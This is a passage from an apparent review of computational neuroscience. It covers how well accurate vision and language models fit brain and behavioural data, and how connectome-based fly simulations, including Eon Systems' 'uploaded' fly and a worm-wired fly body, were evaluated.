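The trade-off appeared again across 135 networks tested on these maps. A small convolutional network with 74.3% accuracy on ImageNet predicted the neurons' responses as well as a very large ResNet with 84.9%. Neither learning without labels nor training on images altered to fool the network helped. The neurons responded to faces, other objects, and things that usually accompany a face. In highly accurate networks, the units that best fitted these neurons often responded strongly to the background.

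These neurons may be an unfair test because they came from patches of cortex that respond most strongly to faces, and ImageNet has no category for faces. But the Brain-Score recordings, which do not have this problem, showed the same trend.

Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025) found in *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* that fit to IT on Brain-Score rose with ImageNet accuracy until accuracy reached about 70%, then fell. At that peak, the best networks explained roughly half of the variance. They also tested about 370 networks from a public library that covers a decade of computer vision. Of these, 111 recognised objects about as accurately as people, and four did better. One of the four, EVA-02 from 2023, predicted IT no better than MobileNetV3, a much smaller network from 2019.

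They then split the library's networks at the turning point and looked for design choices that explained differences in fit. Among the less accurate networks, accuracy and the amount of training data mattered. Among the more accurate ones, none of the factors they tested mattered, including the number of weights, the number of layers, the training data and whether the network was a transformer. The decline therefore has no obvious cause, and this analysis does not support attributing it to transformers or internet-sized datasets.

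### Where people and networks look

Comparing networks with people gives a better idea of what accurate networks have learned to use. In *Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans*, Fel, Rodriguez and colleagues (2022) used an online game called ClickMe, in which a player marks the parts of a photograph that seem most important for recognising the object. The marked parts appear on a blank canvas, and a neural network tries to name the object from them as quickly as possible. Combining many players' marks produced importance maps for 196,499 ImageNet photographs, each giving the probability that a player chose each pixel.

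To make the network's version of the map, Fel and colleagues extended backpropagation to the image and calculated how much the network's output would change if each pixel changed slightly. They correlated the ranking of pixels by this slope with the ranking by the human map, then divided each network's correlation by 0.66, the correlation between two groups of people.

The best of the 84 networks, DenseNet121, scored 38%, a raw correlation of about 0.25. More accurate networks scored lower. ConvNeXt, the most accurate at 85.8%, scored 22%, the same as a network with 63% accuracy. Half the networks did no better than a single average map, which mostly marks the middle of the picture. In the 2025 comparison, the best match was a ResNet trained on images altered to fool it, which captured about half the variance in the human maps. The match dropped steeply among more accurate networks, which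 relied more on features such as background textures and text labels in the picture.

Part of the mismatch could come from the method, because a slope measures how sensitive the answer is to a pixel, which is not quite what a player means by clicking on it. Fel and colleagues also ran an experiment that avoids this problem. They showed people and networks pictures with between 1% and 100% of the important pixels visible, and asked whether there was an animal. The 199 people had 550 milliseconds to decide. Networks with higher ImageNet accuracy were again less human-like in how their accuracy on this task grew as more of the picture became visible.

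Fel and colleagues could not tell whether the best networks had found better ways to recognise objects or were exploiting quirks of ImageNet. Either explanation would fit the argument that training keeps whatever raises the score. For example, a network can lower its loss by using a watermark that tends to appear on photographs of one kind of object, even though the watermark is useless to an animal.

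### A plateau in controlled training

Published networks differ in size, data, training recipe and design all at once. To separate these factors, Gokce and Schrimpf (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream*, trained more than 600 networks, some on as little as one image per category. Fit to the cortex rose with more training and then levelled off without declining, while fit to behaviour, judged by which objects a network confuses with which, kept rising.

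Let C be the total number of arithmetic operations in training, in units of 10¹³. Their fitted curves are

neural fit = 0.48 − 0.55 C^−0.16

behavioural fit = 1 − 1.4 C^−0.06

where 1 is the best score that the noise in the data allows. The table works out both curves for three amounts of training. The last row goes well beyond the networks they trained.

| Operations in training | Neural fit | Behavioural fit |
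|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁶ | 0.30 | 0.08 |
| 10¹⁹ | 0.42 | 0.39 |
| 10²² | 0.46 | 0.60 |

Each row uses a thousand times as much computation as the one above. The first increase adds 0.12 to the neural fit and the second adds 0.04, and no amount of training would take the fit past 0.48. The behavioural curve rises very slowly toward a perfect score, and the claim that it would reach one is an extrapolation.

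Adding images improved the fit more than adding weights. With ten times the computation, the estimated best split is about five times as many images and twice as many weights. The kind of image also mattered, since training on handwritten digits barely improved the fit.

Gokce, Tang and Schrimpf (2026), in *Multimodal Scaling Laws for Task & Data-Optimized Models of Visual Cortex*, extended this to eight datasets. Three came from electrodes in monkeys' brains, and the rest from human brain scans or from sensors that pick up electrical or magnetic signals outside the head. The fit levelled off on all of them. They describe it with the curve

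S = E − A(X + 10^λ)^−α

S is the fit to the brain, and X is the amount of computation, images or weights. E is the level the curve approaches, and A sets how far below E it starts. The exponent α determines how quickly the gap closes. The term 10^λ keeps the curve almost flat until X is comparable to 10^λ.

If E = 0.5, A = 4, α = 0.25 and λ = 4, and X counts images, the fit is 0.10 with no images, 0.16 with 10,000, 0.37 with a million and 0.46 with 100 million. Each further hundredfold increase in images shrinks the gap between the fit and E to about a third of its size.

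The same curve shows how a brain-inspired design can start ahead and then lose its lead. An otherwise identical network with A = 2 would start at 0.30, which is 0.20 ahead. Its lead would shrink to about 0.06 after a million images and 0.02 after 100 million. Something similar happened to CORnet-S, the recurrent network with blocks named after visual areas. It fitted the brain well after very little training, when vision transformers fitted it poorly. With more training the transformers caught up, and some overtook it.

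Convolutional and recurrent networks start with some of the brain's structure. A convolutional network, for instance, shares weights across the image, so it treats an edge on the left like an edge on the right, while a transformer has to learn this from examples. Once the transformer has trained on enough images, the built-in structure gives the convolutional network little advantage in similarity to the brain. Sutton's "bitter lesson" describes the same pattern in task performance, where general methods that use more computation overtake methods that build in human knowledge.

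Quite different networks, including some that learned from unlabelled images and some that learned from captions, reached a similar level of fit to the brain. This partly supports Yamins and Nayebi's prediction that networks good at hard tasks will converge, but the fit levelled off short of perfect.

### Decline or plateau

Both groups used the same IT recordings, by Najib Majaj and colleagues, for part of their work, so the recordings don't explain the disagreement. Linsley's group found that fit to these neurons fell once accuracy passed 70%. In the 2026 study, fit to them had a correlation of 0.83 with accuracy among networks trained on ImageNet.

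Gokce and colleagues found a strong correlation between accuracy and brain fit largely because they included many badly trained networks, which both recognise objects poorly and fit the brain poorly. When they kept only networks above 40% accuracy, the correlation was still 0.67. But 40% is far below the supposed turning point, so a rise between 40% and 70% could hide a small fall above 70%. Their check on very large networks used only 12 published ones, which followed the plateau.

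Linsley's trend lines follow only the networks with the best fit at each level of accuracy, while the scaling curves follow all the networks. The best fit among many networks will usually be higher than the best fit among a few by chance alone, so Linsley's lines may bend down partly because fewer networks reach the highest accuracies.

Another possible reason is the mapping, the fitted step that turns a layer's activity into predicted responses. Linsley's group compressed each layer into a few combined signals before fitting. The 2026 study kept tens of thousands of signals and penalised large coefficients, which may suit large networks better. However, the 2024 study used Brain-Score's tests and also found a plateau, so the mapping is probably not the main reason.

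The plateau seems the safer conclusion because it comes from networks that differ in known ways. The decline may well be real for the most accurate published networks, but nobody has identified its cause. The two groups agree that raising accuracy beyond roughly 70% has brought little or no improvement in fit to the cortex.

Some of the plateau may come from the measurement. *Only Brains Align with Brains* (2026) reports that the best vision models predict a person's brain responses as well as another person's brain does, or better, in almost all the visual regions it tested. When many models score this well, the test can no longer rank them. Representational similarity analysis, which needs no fitted mapping, did not show this problem. *Beyond Prediction Accuracy* (2026) found cases where a trained network and a random one predicted brain responses about equally well but captured different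 aspects of them.

The amount of brain data used to fit the mapping also limits the score. Gokce and colleagues found that the score rose steadily as they used more image-response pairs, and for four of the datasets the fitted curves headed towards a perfect score. So E, the level at which more training stops helping, depends partly on how much brain data is used.

### Human behaviour and the early visual areas

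Parthasarathy, Hénaff and Simoncelli (2023), in *Layerwise complexity-matched learning yields an improved model of cortical area V2*, found that accuracy among Brain-Score's networks correlated at 0.57 with similarity to human recognition behaviour, and more weakly with fit to IT. Accuracy had no correlation, or a slightly negative one, with fit to V1 and V2.

They found the behavioural result unsurprising, since people wrote the labels that the networks learn to reproduce. It is also compatible with the ClickMe result, because a person and a network can make the same mistake for different reasons. Both might take a wolf in a picture for a dog, the person because of the ears and the network because of the snow. Whether networks are becoming more human-like depends on whether one compares their answers or the evidence they use.

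For the early areas, Gokce and colleagues did find positive correlations with accuracy, of 0.38 in V1 and 0.53 in V2, using recordings from the same experiment. Their badly trained networks probably explain the difference between the studies here too. In both studies, the link is weakest at the start of the visual system.

Parthasarathy and colleagues think that training for recognition constrains the early layers too little. The loss depends only on the final answer, and a large network can reach the right answer from many different early features. V1 and V2 serve many purposes besides recognizing objects, so that task alone is unlikely to determine what they do.

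### Language models

In 2021 the largest version of GPT-2 fitted recordings of people's language areas best, and later studies reported that the fit kept improving with model size. Oota, Rowtula and colleagues (2026), in *Linguistic properties and model scale in brain encoding*, found that the improvement ends early. They tested models from three families, with 1 to 14 billion weights, against fMRI recordings of nine people listening to stories.

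In the Qwen2.5 family, the models with 3 billion and 14 billion weights fitted the brain recordings equally well, with an average difference of 0.000 on a scale where 1 is the fit expected from other people's recordings. The 1.5-billion model was worse by 0.073. The pattern was the same in the other two families and in recordings of the same nine people reading. Small models could do well on tests of grammar and meaning and still fit the brain poorly. Some ways of compressing a larger model made it worse at syntax and discourse but barely changed its fit to the brain.

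The 3-billion-parameter model scored about 0.92, leaving little room for a larger one to improve. Oota and colleagues also gave every model only the last 20 words as context, which removes one of the main advantages of a large model. The result is good evidence that size alone adds little under these conditions, but larger models might still improve if they could use a whole story.

Reading times show an actual decline. People spend longer on words they did not expect, and researchers measure unexpectedness as surprisal:

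surprisal = −log₂ p

where p is the probability that a language model gave the word. A word with a probability of 1/4 has a surprisal of 2 bits, and one with a probability of 1/1,000 has about 10. *Beyond Static and Linear* (2026) describes the usual test. Researchers first predict reading times from simple properties, such as a word's length, its frequency, and the length and frequency of the word before it. They then add the model's surprisal and measure how much better the prediction becomes on data they have set aside.

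At first, better language models predicted human reading times more accurately. From about 2021, several groups found the reverse for large transformers. Oh and Schuler found in 2023 that the fit to reading times improved until a model had trained on about 2 billion words, then got worse. One explanation is that large models learn to predict rare words that human readers don't expect. Suppose a small model gives an unusual surname a probability of 1/1,000 and a large one, trained on far more text, gives it 1/10. The surprisal falls from about 10 bits to 3.3, but a reader who has never seen the name still slows down.

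*The Inverse Scaling Effect of Pre-Trained Language Model Surprisal* (2025) concludes that the effect does not arise because large models saw the test passages during training. *Surprisal from Larger Transformer-based Language Models Predicts fMRI Data More Poorly* (2025) found the same effect in brain scans, so it is not limited to eye movements. This does not contradict Oota and colleagues, who used the models' internal activity instead of surprisal. That activity consists of thousands of signals, and a fit can reweight them to ignore information that a large model has and a person lacks. Surprisal is a single number, so it cannot be corrected this way.

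Michaelov and Levy (2026), in *N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best*, offer a more specific explanation, that reading speed depends mostly on very simple statistics. An n-gram probability is the chance of a word given only the n − 1 words before it, estimated from counts in a large collection of text. In eye-tracking data from 470 people, a word's overall frequency and its probability given just the previous word correlated better with reading time than probabilities based on longer sequences did. They then tracked ten transformers through training, the largest with 12 billion weights. The models' surprisal generally matched reading times best early in training, when it was most similar to n-gram surprisal.

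Michaelov and Levy argue that this makes sense given the timing of reading. Readers usually leave a word within 250 milliseconds, and the eyes need over 100 milliseconds of that to prepare the next movement. The brain response associated with a word's meaning comes 300 to 500 milliseconds after the word appears, so the eyes often have to move on before the reader has fully worked out the sentence so far. This account of ordinary reading is plausible, but the main evidence for it is that two curves peak at about the same time, and other properties of a model also change as it trains. They do not claim that wider context never affects reading.

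The decline is now well established for English, but its cause is unsettled. *A Systematic Analysis of the Predictive Power of LM Surprisal in Reading* (October 2026), a study of Chinese, lists competing explanations. One is that larger models predict too little reading time for names and too much for words like "the". The study also suggests that the trend may depend on the genre of the text.

Next-word prediction had looked like an objective that brains and language models might share. If they do share it, they have very different resources for it. Michaelov and Levy note that a model fits reading times better when its memory is limited or when it is made to favour recent words, though both changes would normally make it a worse language model.

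### Adding people and brains to the objective

If networks drift away from the brain because the loss ignores the difference, a loss that includes the difference should bring them back. Fel and colleagues tried this with a method they call the neural harmonizer. In simplified notation, their loss is

L = recognition loss + λ₁ Σᵢ ‖Nᵢ − Hᵢ‖ + λ₂ Σ w²

Hᵢ is the human importance map of a photograph and Nᵢ is the network's, both at level of detail i, from fine to blurred. Before comparing the maps, the computer rescales them to the same average and spread and sets below-average values to zero, so only the pattern of important regions counts. The last term discourages large weights. Photographs without a human map contribute only to the recognition loss.

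A harmonised vision transformer's agreement with human maps rose from 28.7% to 72.6%, and its accuracy on ImageNet rose by 4%. Fel and colleagues trained three other networks this way. Two also gained accuracy, and the third gained very little. The harmonised transformer's decisions in the animal experiment also became more like people's, although the loss did not include that task.

The test on neurons is more informative, because no neural data went into the training. Linsley and colleagues harmonised six networks and found that, on average, the harmonised networks predicted the spatially mapped IT neurons significantly better than the best ordinary network did. Since the architectures stayed the same, the poor fit of ordinary networks must come largely from their training. The harmonised networks still explained only 50–60% of the variance in the neurons' activity.

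The gain in accuracy suggests that engineers may not have to choose between a good score and a human-like network. But the method requires people to mark hundreds of thousands of pictures by hand, and Fel and colleagues lacked the resources to try it on the largest models. Engineers can usually raise accuracy more cheaply by collecting more images.

Parthasarathy and colleagues changed the training objective without using any human data. They trained a two-layer network to respond similarly to two distorted copies of the same image patch, while keeping its units from duplicating one another. The second layer saw patches twice as wide as the first and distortions twice as strong, so each layer's task suited its abilities. Each layer also had its own loss, and no error passed between them. The trained network predicted V2 responses better than earlier models with the same architecture. They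 then froze these two layers and trained more layers on top for recognition. The full network handled unfamiliar kinds of images better than networks trained in the usual way, and its behaviour was more like people's.

The most direct approach is to train on brain recordings. Gokce and colleagues took networks that already recognised objects and first fitted a linear mapping from each network to the recordings. They then froze the mapping and adjusted the network's own weights to reduce

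L = λ₁ L_image + λ₂ L_neural

L_image is the usual recognition loss, and L_neural is the squared difference between predicted and recorded responses. For a small vision transformer, the average fit rose from 0.529 to 0.535, while accuracy fell from 78.3% to 76.9%. The fit of the largest transformer tested rose slightly more, from 0.539 to 0.547. Two convolutional networks hardly benefited.

The gains were small but seem real. Training on one dataset usually improved the fit to the others, even when one came from brain scans and the other from electrodes on the scalp. The gains kept growing with the number of recordings on every dataset except the noisiest, so the method may do better with larger datasets. For now, improving the measurement helps more than changing the network. A new mapping that shares most of its coefficients across people and animals raised the average fit from 0.516 to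 0.527 without changing the network, about twice the transformer's gain from fine-tuning.

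## 2024–2026: Brain wiring diagrams joined to trained parts

Gokce and colleagues took networks trained on a task and added brain recordings to the loss. Other researchers start instead from a measured nervous system, usually from its connectome, a map of its neurons and the synapses between them. They then use an objective function to fill in what nobody has measured. A connectome shows the wiring cell by cell, whereas the builders of the rat cortex model had to infer most of theirs from statistics.

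### What a connectome records

To make a connectome, researchers stain a brain with heavy metals, slice it very thinly and photograph the slices with an electron microscope. Software traces each cell's branches through the images, and people correct its mistakes. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, puts the correction work at 33 person-years for the first version of FlyWire, a connectome of the adult fruit fly's brain.

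The fly connectome is a table with a row and a column for each of the fly's roughly 139,000 neurons. Each entry gives the number of synapses from one neuron to another. Most entries are zero because most pairs of neurons have no synapses between them. The first connectome, published in 1986, covered the 302 neurons of the worm *C. elegans*.

The table counts synapses but does not show how strong they are, how quickly they pass current, or how readily each cell fires. It does not directly show whether a connection excites or inhibits, so researchers infer this from the look of the synapses or from the genes active in each cell type. In The Transmitter's *Connectomics 2.0*, the neuroscientist Eve Marder points out that fly connectomes also lack electrical synapses, which pass current directly between cells and may form many parallel pathways. Connectomes omit neuromodulators such as dopamine,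 and because each one captures a single animal at one moment, they do not show the effect of experience. A map of the brain alone leaves out the muscles and sense organs it works with.

Neuroscientists have long disagreed about how much these gaps matter. In a 2012 debate, Sebastian Seung argued that a complete map of the brain's connections could reveal its computations. J. Anthony Movshon replied that knowing every connection would still not explain how the brain turns electrical signals into behaviour.

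### Synapse counts without training

Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, tested how far the counts go by themselves. They simulated 127,400 neurons of the fly's brain as leaky integrate-and-fire cells, all with the same threshold and the same leak. The weight of the connection from neuron j to neuron i is

wᵢⱼ = 0.275 mV × (number of synapses) × (+1 if j excites, −1 if j inhibits)

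They adjusted only the 0.275 millivolts, choosing it so that sugar-sensing cells firing 100 times a second drove a feeding neuron to roughly 80% of its maximum rate. They took every other constant from earlier studies.

In their equations, a spike adds w to an input that fades within a few milliseconds. The voltage follows this input slowly, so it rises by at most about 16% of w. For a connection of 100 synapses, w is 27.5 millivolts, and one spike raises the voltage by about 4.3 millivolts. The threshold is 7 millivolts above rest, so one such spike does not make the receiving cell fire, but two arriving together do.

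Shiu and colleagues chose feeding as their main test because the connectome contains both ends of the circuit, from the taste cells to the motor neurons. A hungry fly that tastes sugar extends its proboscis, or feeding tube, and a motor neuron called MN9 lifts the tube's largest segment. In the simulation, activating the sugar-sensing cells made MN9 fire in every run. When they randomly shuffled the weights, keeping the same mix of strong and weak ones, MN9 fired in only 1 of 100 runs, so the result depends on the fly's particular wiring.

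They next activated 106 cell types one at a time. The model predicted that 11 of them would make MN9 fire. In living flies altered so that light would switch on a chosen cell type, 10 of those 11 types made the flies lift the proboscis when activated, and so did 4 of the other 95.

The model also made a new prediction about Ir94e neurons, taste cells that earlier work had suggested attract flies to low concentrations of salt. In the simulation, these cells inhibited MN9, though not enough to cancel a strong sugar signal. Likewise, when light activated the cells in real flies, fewer flies extended the proboscis to a weak sugar solution, but they still responded to a strong one.

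Of the 164 predictions that Shiu and colleagues could test, 91% agreed with experiments. This figure makes the model look slightly better than it is, because most of the 106 cell types in the screen have no effect on the motor neuron MN9. Always predicting "no effect" would have been right for 92 of them, while the model was right for 101. Without the screen, the model's accuracy was 84%, which is still impressive for a model with one adjustable number.

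The model's errors came mostly from known gaps. Its neurons are silent until something excites them, so inhibiting a silent cell changes nothing, and the model cannot reproduce one inhibitory cell freeing a circuit from another's inhibition. It also missed the role of a cell that probably works through neuropeptides, chemical signals the model leaves out. The results depended heavily on which transmitters Shiu and colleagues treated as inhibitory. They assumed that glutamate inhibits, and when they reversed this, bitter tastes no longer suppressed feeding in the simulation.

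### Fixed wiring and learned strengths

Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024), in *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, used training to estimate what the connectome leaves out. They modelled 64 types of cell in the part of the fly's brain that detects visual motion. Each cell's voltage follows

τ dVᵢ/dt = −Vᵢ + Vrest + Σⱼ wᵢⱼ f(Vⱼ) + eᵢ

where f is the rectifier and e is the light signal, which only the photoreceptors receive. Each weight is a product of three numbers:

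wᵢⱼ = α σ N

The synapse count N and the sign σ stay fixed. Training sets α, the strength of a single synapse, along with the time constant τ and the resting voltage Vrest. Cells of the same type share τ and Vrest. All connections from one cell type to another share one α, so a connection with ten synapses is exactly twice as strong as one with five.

These rules leave 734 numbers to learn for 45,669 neurons and about 1.5 million connections. A network of that size with no wiring data would have about 2.2 billion to learn.

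Lappalainen and colleagues used backpropagation to train the model to estimate how each part of the scene was moving in 23 sequences from the animated film *Sintel*. A small decoder, trained at the same time, converted the simulated fly cells' activity into the estimate. Detecting motion requires comparing different instants, but the decoder received the activity from only one instant, so the comparison had to happen in the simulated cells.

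They trained 50 versions of the network and compared the ten best with 26 published studies of living flies, whose recordings they had not used in training. Experimenters already knew whether each of 32 cell types responds more to brightening or dimming light, and the median prediction of the ten versions was right for all 32. The versions also reproduced a central finding about fly vision, that T4 cells detect moving bright edges and T5 cells detect moving dark ones.

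Further tests separated the effect of the wiring from that of the task. With the real wiring but random values for the 734 numbers, the model still predicted which cells prefer light or dark, but it did poorly at predicting which direction of motion they prefer. A model given only a list of which cell types connect, and trained to set the rest, predicted the cells' activity poorly. Predicting both properties well required the detailed wiring and the task.

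Grid-cell networks had already shown that a task alone can leave the mechanism open. Here the wiring narrowed the possible mechanisms but still left more than one. In real flies, one subtype of T4 cell responds to upward motion. Among the 50 versions of the network, this subtype preferred upward motion in some, downward motion in others, and neither in the rest. The average task errors for these three groups were 5.297, 5.316 and 5.357, respectively. The correct versions scored best, but their lead over the reversed ones was under half a percent, which is too small to rely on the score alone. Recordings can help, because in the reversed versions two of the cell types that feed T4 also had the wrong preference for light or dark. Measuring either cell type would rule those versions out.

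Lappalainen and colleagues suspected that the method worked partly because fly neurons connect to few of their possible partners. They tested this on artificial networks that read handwritten digits. They copied only the pattern of connections from each network into a new one, then trained the new network on the same task. The activity of matching units in the two networks had a median correlation of 0.85 when 10% of the possible connections existed, but 0.38 when 80% did, presumably because a denser network has more ways to do the task. Adding a rough estimate of each connection's strength raised the correlation above 0.9 at every density.

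Thomas Clandinin and Timothy Currier of Stanford University measured responses across the medulla, a large visual area in the fly, and found that connectome-based models largely predict whether a cell prefers light or dark spots but are less reliable about details. For example, cell types that share an input do not necessarily respond alike. Clandinin told The Transmitter that such simulations give a sketch of what an area does and that researchers should not read too much into any single cell.

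### The "uploaded" fly

In March 2026 the San Francisco company Eon Systems released a video of a simulated fly that walks towards food, stops to clean its antennae and then eats, while dots beside it show its neurons' activity. In *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly*, the company's chief executive, Andregg (2026), called it "a real uploaded animal" with "91% behavior accuracy". He attributed the result to the wiring, the synapse counts and signs, and a simple neuron model, and took this as evidence of how much information the wiring holds. He acknowledged that the connectome did not include the body, so the company could not trace the motor neurons that move it, and that the fly could not form long-term memories.

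Two days later Eon Systems published a technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026). Nearly all the parts came from earlier work. The brain was the model by Shiu, who had by then joined the company, and the visual system was Lappalainen's. The body was NeuroMechFly, an academic simulation with 87 joints. The walking controllers were slightly modified versions of ones that others had already trained to imitate real flies.

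The parts run in a loop of 15-millisecond steps. An event in the virtual world, such as a foot touching sugar, activates the matching sensory cells in the brain model. The brain model runs for one step, and the program then reads the activity of a few descending neurons, which in a real fly carry commands from the brain to the nerve cord. Two of them set the steering, another sets the forward speed, and others trigger grooming. MN9 triggers feeding. Controllers in the body turn these commands into leg movements, which change what the fly senses, and the loop repeats.

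The brain model therefore determines when the fly walks or turns, but it does not compute how to move the six legs. Eon compared this to predicting a car's path from its steering wheel and pedals without simulating the engine. A real fly has more than 1,000 descending neurons. Eon's engineers used only a few and set by hand how strongly each one affected the body. They described the visual activity as "decorative" because it hardly influenced the simulated fly's behavior.

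Andregg's announcement does not explain the 91%. The figure matches the share of Shiu's predictions that held up in 2024, and most of those predictions concerned whether a cell type drives a single motor neuron. The technical account includes no measurement of how accurately the fly in the video behaves.

Eon's engineers also wrote that nobody should yet take the result as proof that structure alone can reproduce a fly's full behaviour. Shiu went further in The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*, saying the simulation was "not a full blown copy of a fly" and that he might prefer to call it a digital twin or an embodied model. These descriptions are fair but hard to reconcile with the word "uploaded".

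Critics objected less to the engineering than to the conclusions drawn from it. According to the Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded*, a body already trained to walk can turn almost any signal into something that looks like behaviour, which can hide a brain model's mistakes. The foundation promotes brain emulation research, so it has no obvious reason to belittle progress in the field. Srinivas Turaga, who led the work on the visual model, told The Transmitter that any random network joined to the body in this way might produce a walking fly.

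### A worm's wiring in a fly's body

*The digital sphinx* (Brunton, Abe and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this problem by connecting the wiring of a worm to the simulated body of a fly. Bingni Brunton's group at the University of Washington had begun the work before Eon's announcement and released it about two weeks afterwards. eLife published it with reviews in August.

They modelled the worm's 302 neurons with weights set by synapse counts and signs, much as Shiu did, and trained none of these weights. The cells had graded activity, as most worm neurons do, instead of spikes. The fly's body had 148 sensors reporting the angles of its legs and body and how they were changing. The worm's 82 sensory neurons received a fixed random mixture of these signals, with no attempt to match signals to neurons by sense.

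The only trained part was an artificial network that took the activity of the worm's motor neurons and produced commands for the 42 actuators that move the fly's six legs. Brunton and colleagues trained it by reinforcement learning to make the joints follow the paths measured in real walking flies.

The simulated fly walked with realistic joint angles and leg coordination, although a worm has no legs and a fly has more leg motor neurons than a worm has neurons in total. Activity in the worm's simulated neurons rose and fell in step with the legs. Brunton and colleagues attribute this rhythm to feedback from the moving legs, though it might look like a walking circuit at work.

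A trained decoder can produce the same movement from different wiring. For example, a leg might need a force of 2 at one moment in a step and −1 at a later one. If neuron A's activity is 1 and then 0, while neuron B's stays at 1, a decoder that multiplies A by 3 and B by −1 and adds the results gives those forces. If different wiring changed A's activity to 0 and then 1, multipliers of −3 and 2 would give the same forces. The leg would move identically, so nobody could tell from its movement which wiring was used. The real decoder was more complicated than a weighted sum and learned by trial and error, but it could also compensate for a change in wiring.

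Engineers have long used this effect deliberately in reservoir computing. A fixed, randomly connected network turns its input into many varied signals, and training adjusts only the part that reads them. Brunton and colleagues think the worm's connectome served as the fixed network and that a random one would have worked equally well.

### Controls for a trained interface

The group did not run the random network. One eLife reviewer asked them to replace the worm's wiring with random connections, shuffle it, or substitute some other simple system. Another noted that worms crawl by rhythmic bending, so their circuits might contribute a useful rhythm and not just arbitrary signals. Cutting off the signals from the legs would help settle this, since any rhythm that remained would have to come from the worm's wiring. A third reviewer suspected that walking is an easy case because many circuits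 can produce a rhythm, and that steering by sight would be a harder test.

The missing control weakens the claim that any network would work, but a single example is enough to support the main point. If a fly's body can walk realistically with a worm's wiring, realistic walking is not evidence that a model contains the right wiring. The editors judged the evidence for this point solid but asked for more analysis and a fuller description of the methods.

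Whether the same reasoning discredits a model that combines a connectome with training depends on how much freedom the trained parts have and whether researchers test the model on something it was not trained to match.

| Model | Wiring | Adjustable parts | Test beyond the training goal | Result with altered wiring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shiu and colleagues | fly brain | one number | 164 predictions, 91% correct | MN9 fired in 1 of 100 shuffled runs |
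| Lappalainen and colleagues | fly visual system | 734 numbers and a decoder | recordings from 26 studies | poor predictions when only cell-type connections were known |
| Eon Systems | fly brain and visual system | hand-set links, pre-trained walking | none reported | none reported |
| Brunton and colleagues | worm | motor decoder | none | random wiring not tried |

Lappalainen's model also had a trained decoder, but when the team tested the decoder alone, it could not detect motion and did worse than the full model. A comparable test of the sphinx would send the body's signals straight to the motor decoder, bypassing the worm. If the fly still walked, the worm would have contributed nothing.

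Another safeguard is to leave the connections between brain and body untrained. If each simulated sensor feeds the neurons known to carry its signal, and each motor neuron drives its own muscle, no trained part can compensate for wrong wiring. Shiu's feeding test came close to this, since it ran from identified taste cells to an identified motor neuron. Brunton and colleagues call accurate connections of this kind the most critical requirement. They add that training the connectome's weights would have made the problem worse by giving the model even more ways to fit the behaviour.

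That warning also applies in principle to Lappalainen's method. In its defence, the training did not use recordings of individual cells, so agreement with them was not guaranteed. The third eLife reviewer asked how Brunton's group could have recognised a meaningless model if they had used a fly's brain and the correct sensors. Comparing the simulated neurons with recordings from living flies is probably the best available answer, and the Carboncopies Foundation recommends much the same.

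Until recently, a trained or hand-made interface was hard to avoid because the connectome used in the Shiu and Eon models covers only the brain. In September 2026, Google and the Janelia Research Campus released a map of a male fly's whole central nervous system (Google Research, *A connectomics milestone*). The map has more than 166,000 neurons (TechSpot, *Google mapped a fly's nervous system*, 2026) and includes the ventral nerve cord, the fly's counterpart of a spinal cord. A simulation can now, in principle, follow a command from the brain to the motor neurons of the legs.

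The first popular uses of the map had the same problem as earlier work. Within days, programmers posted videos of the fly's connectome playing Doom and Beat Saber. Mineault examined the projects with published code and found that most did not run a full loop from sensing to movement. The Beat Saber player was trained on a single track, could not play others, and made little use of visual input. Other projects trained a very flexible network on top of the connectome or changed the connectome's weights by backpropagation, which he thinks leaves the connectome "beside the point".
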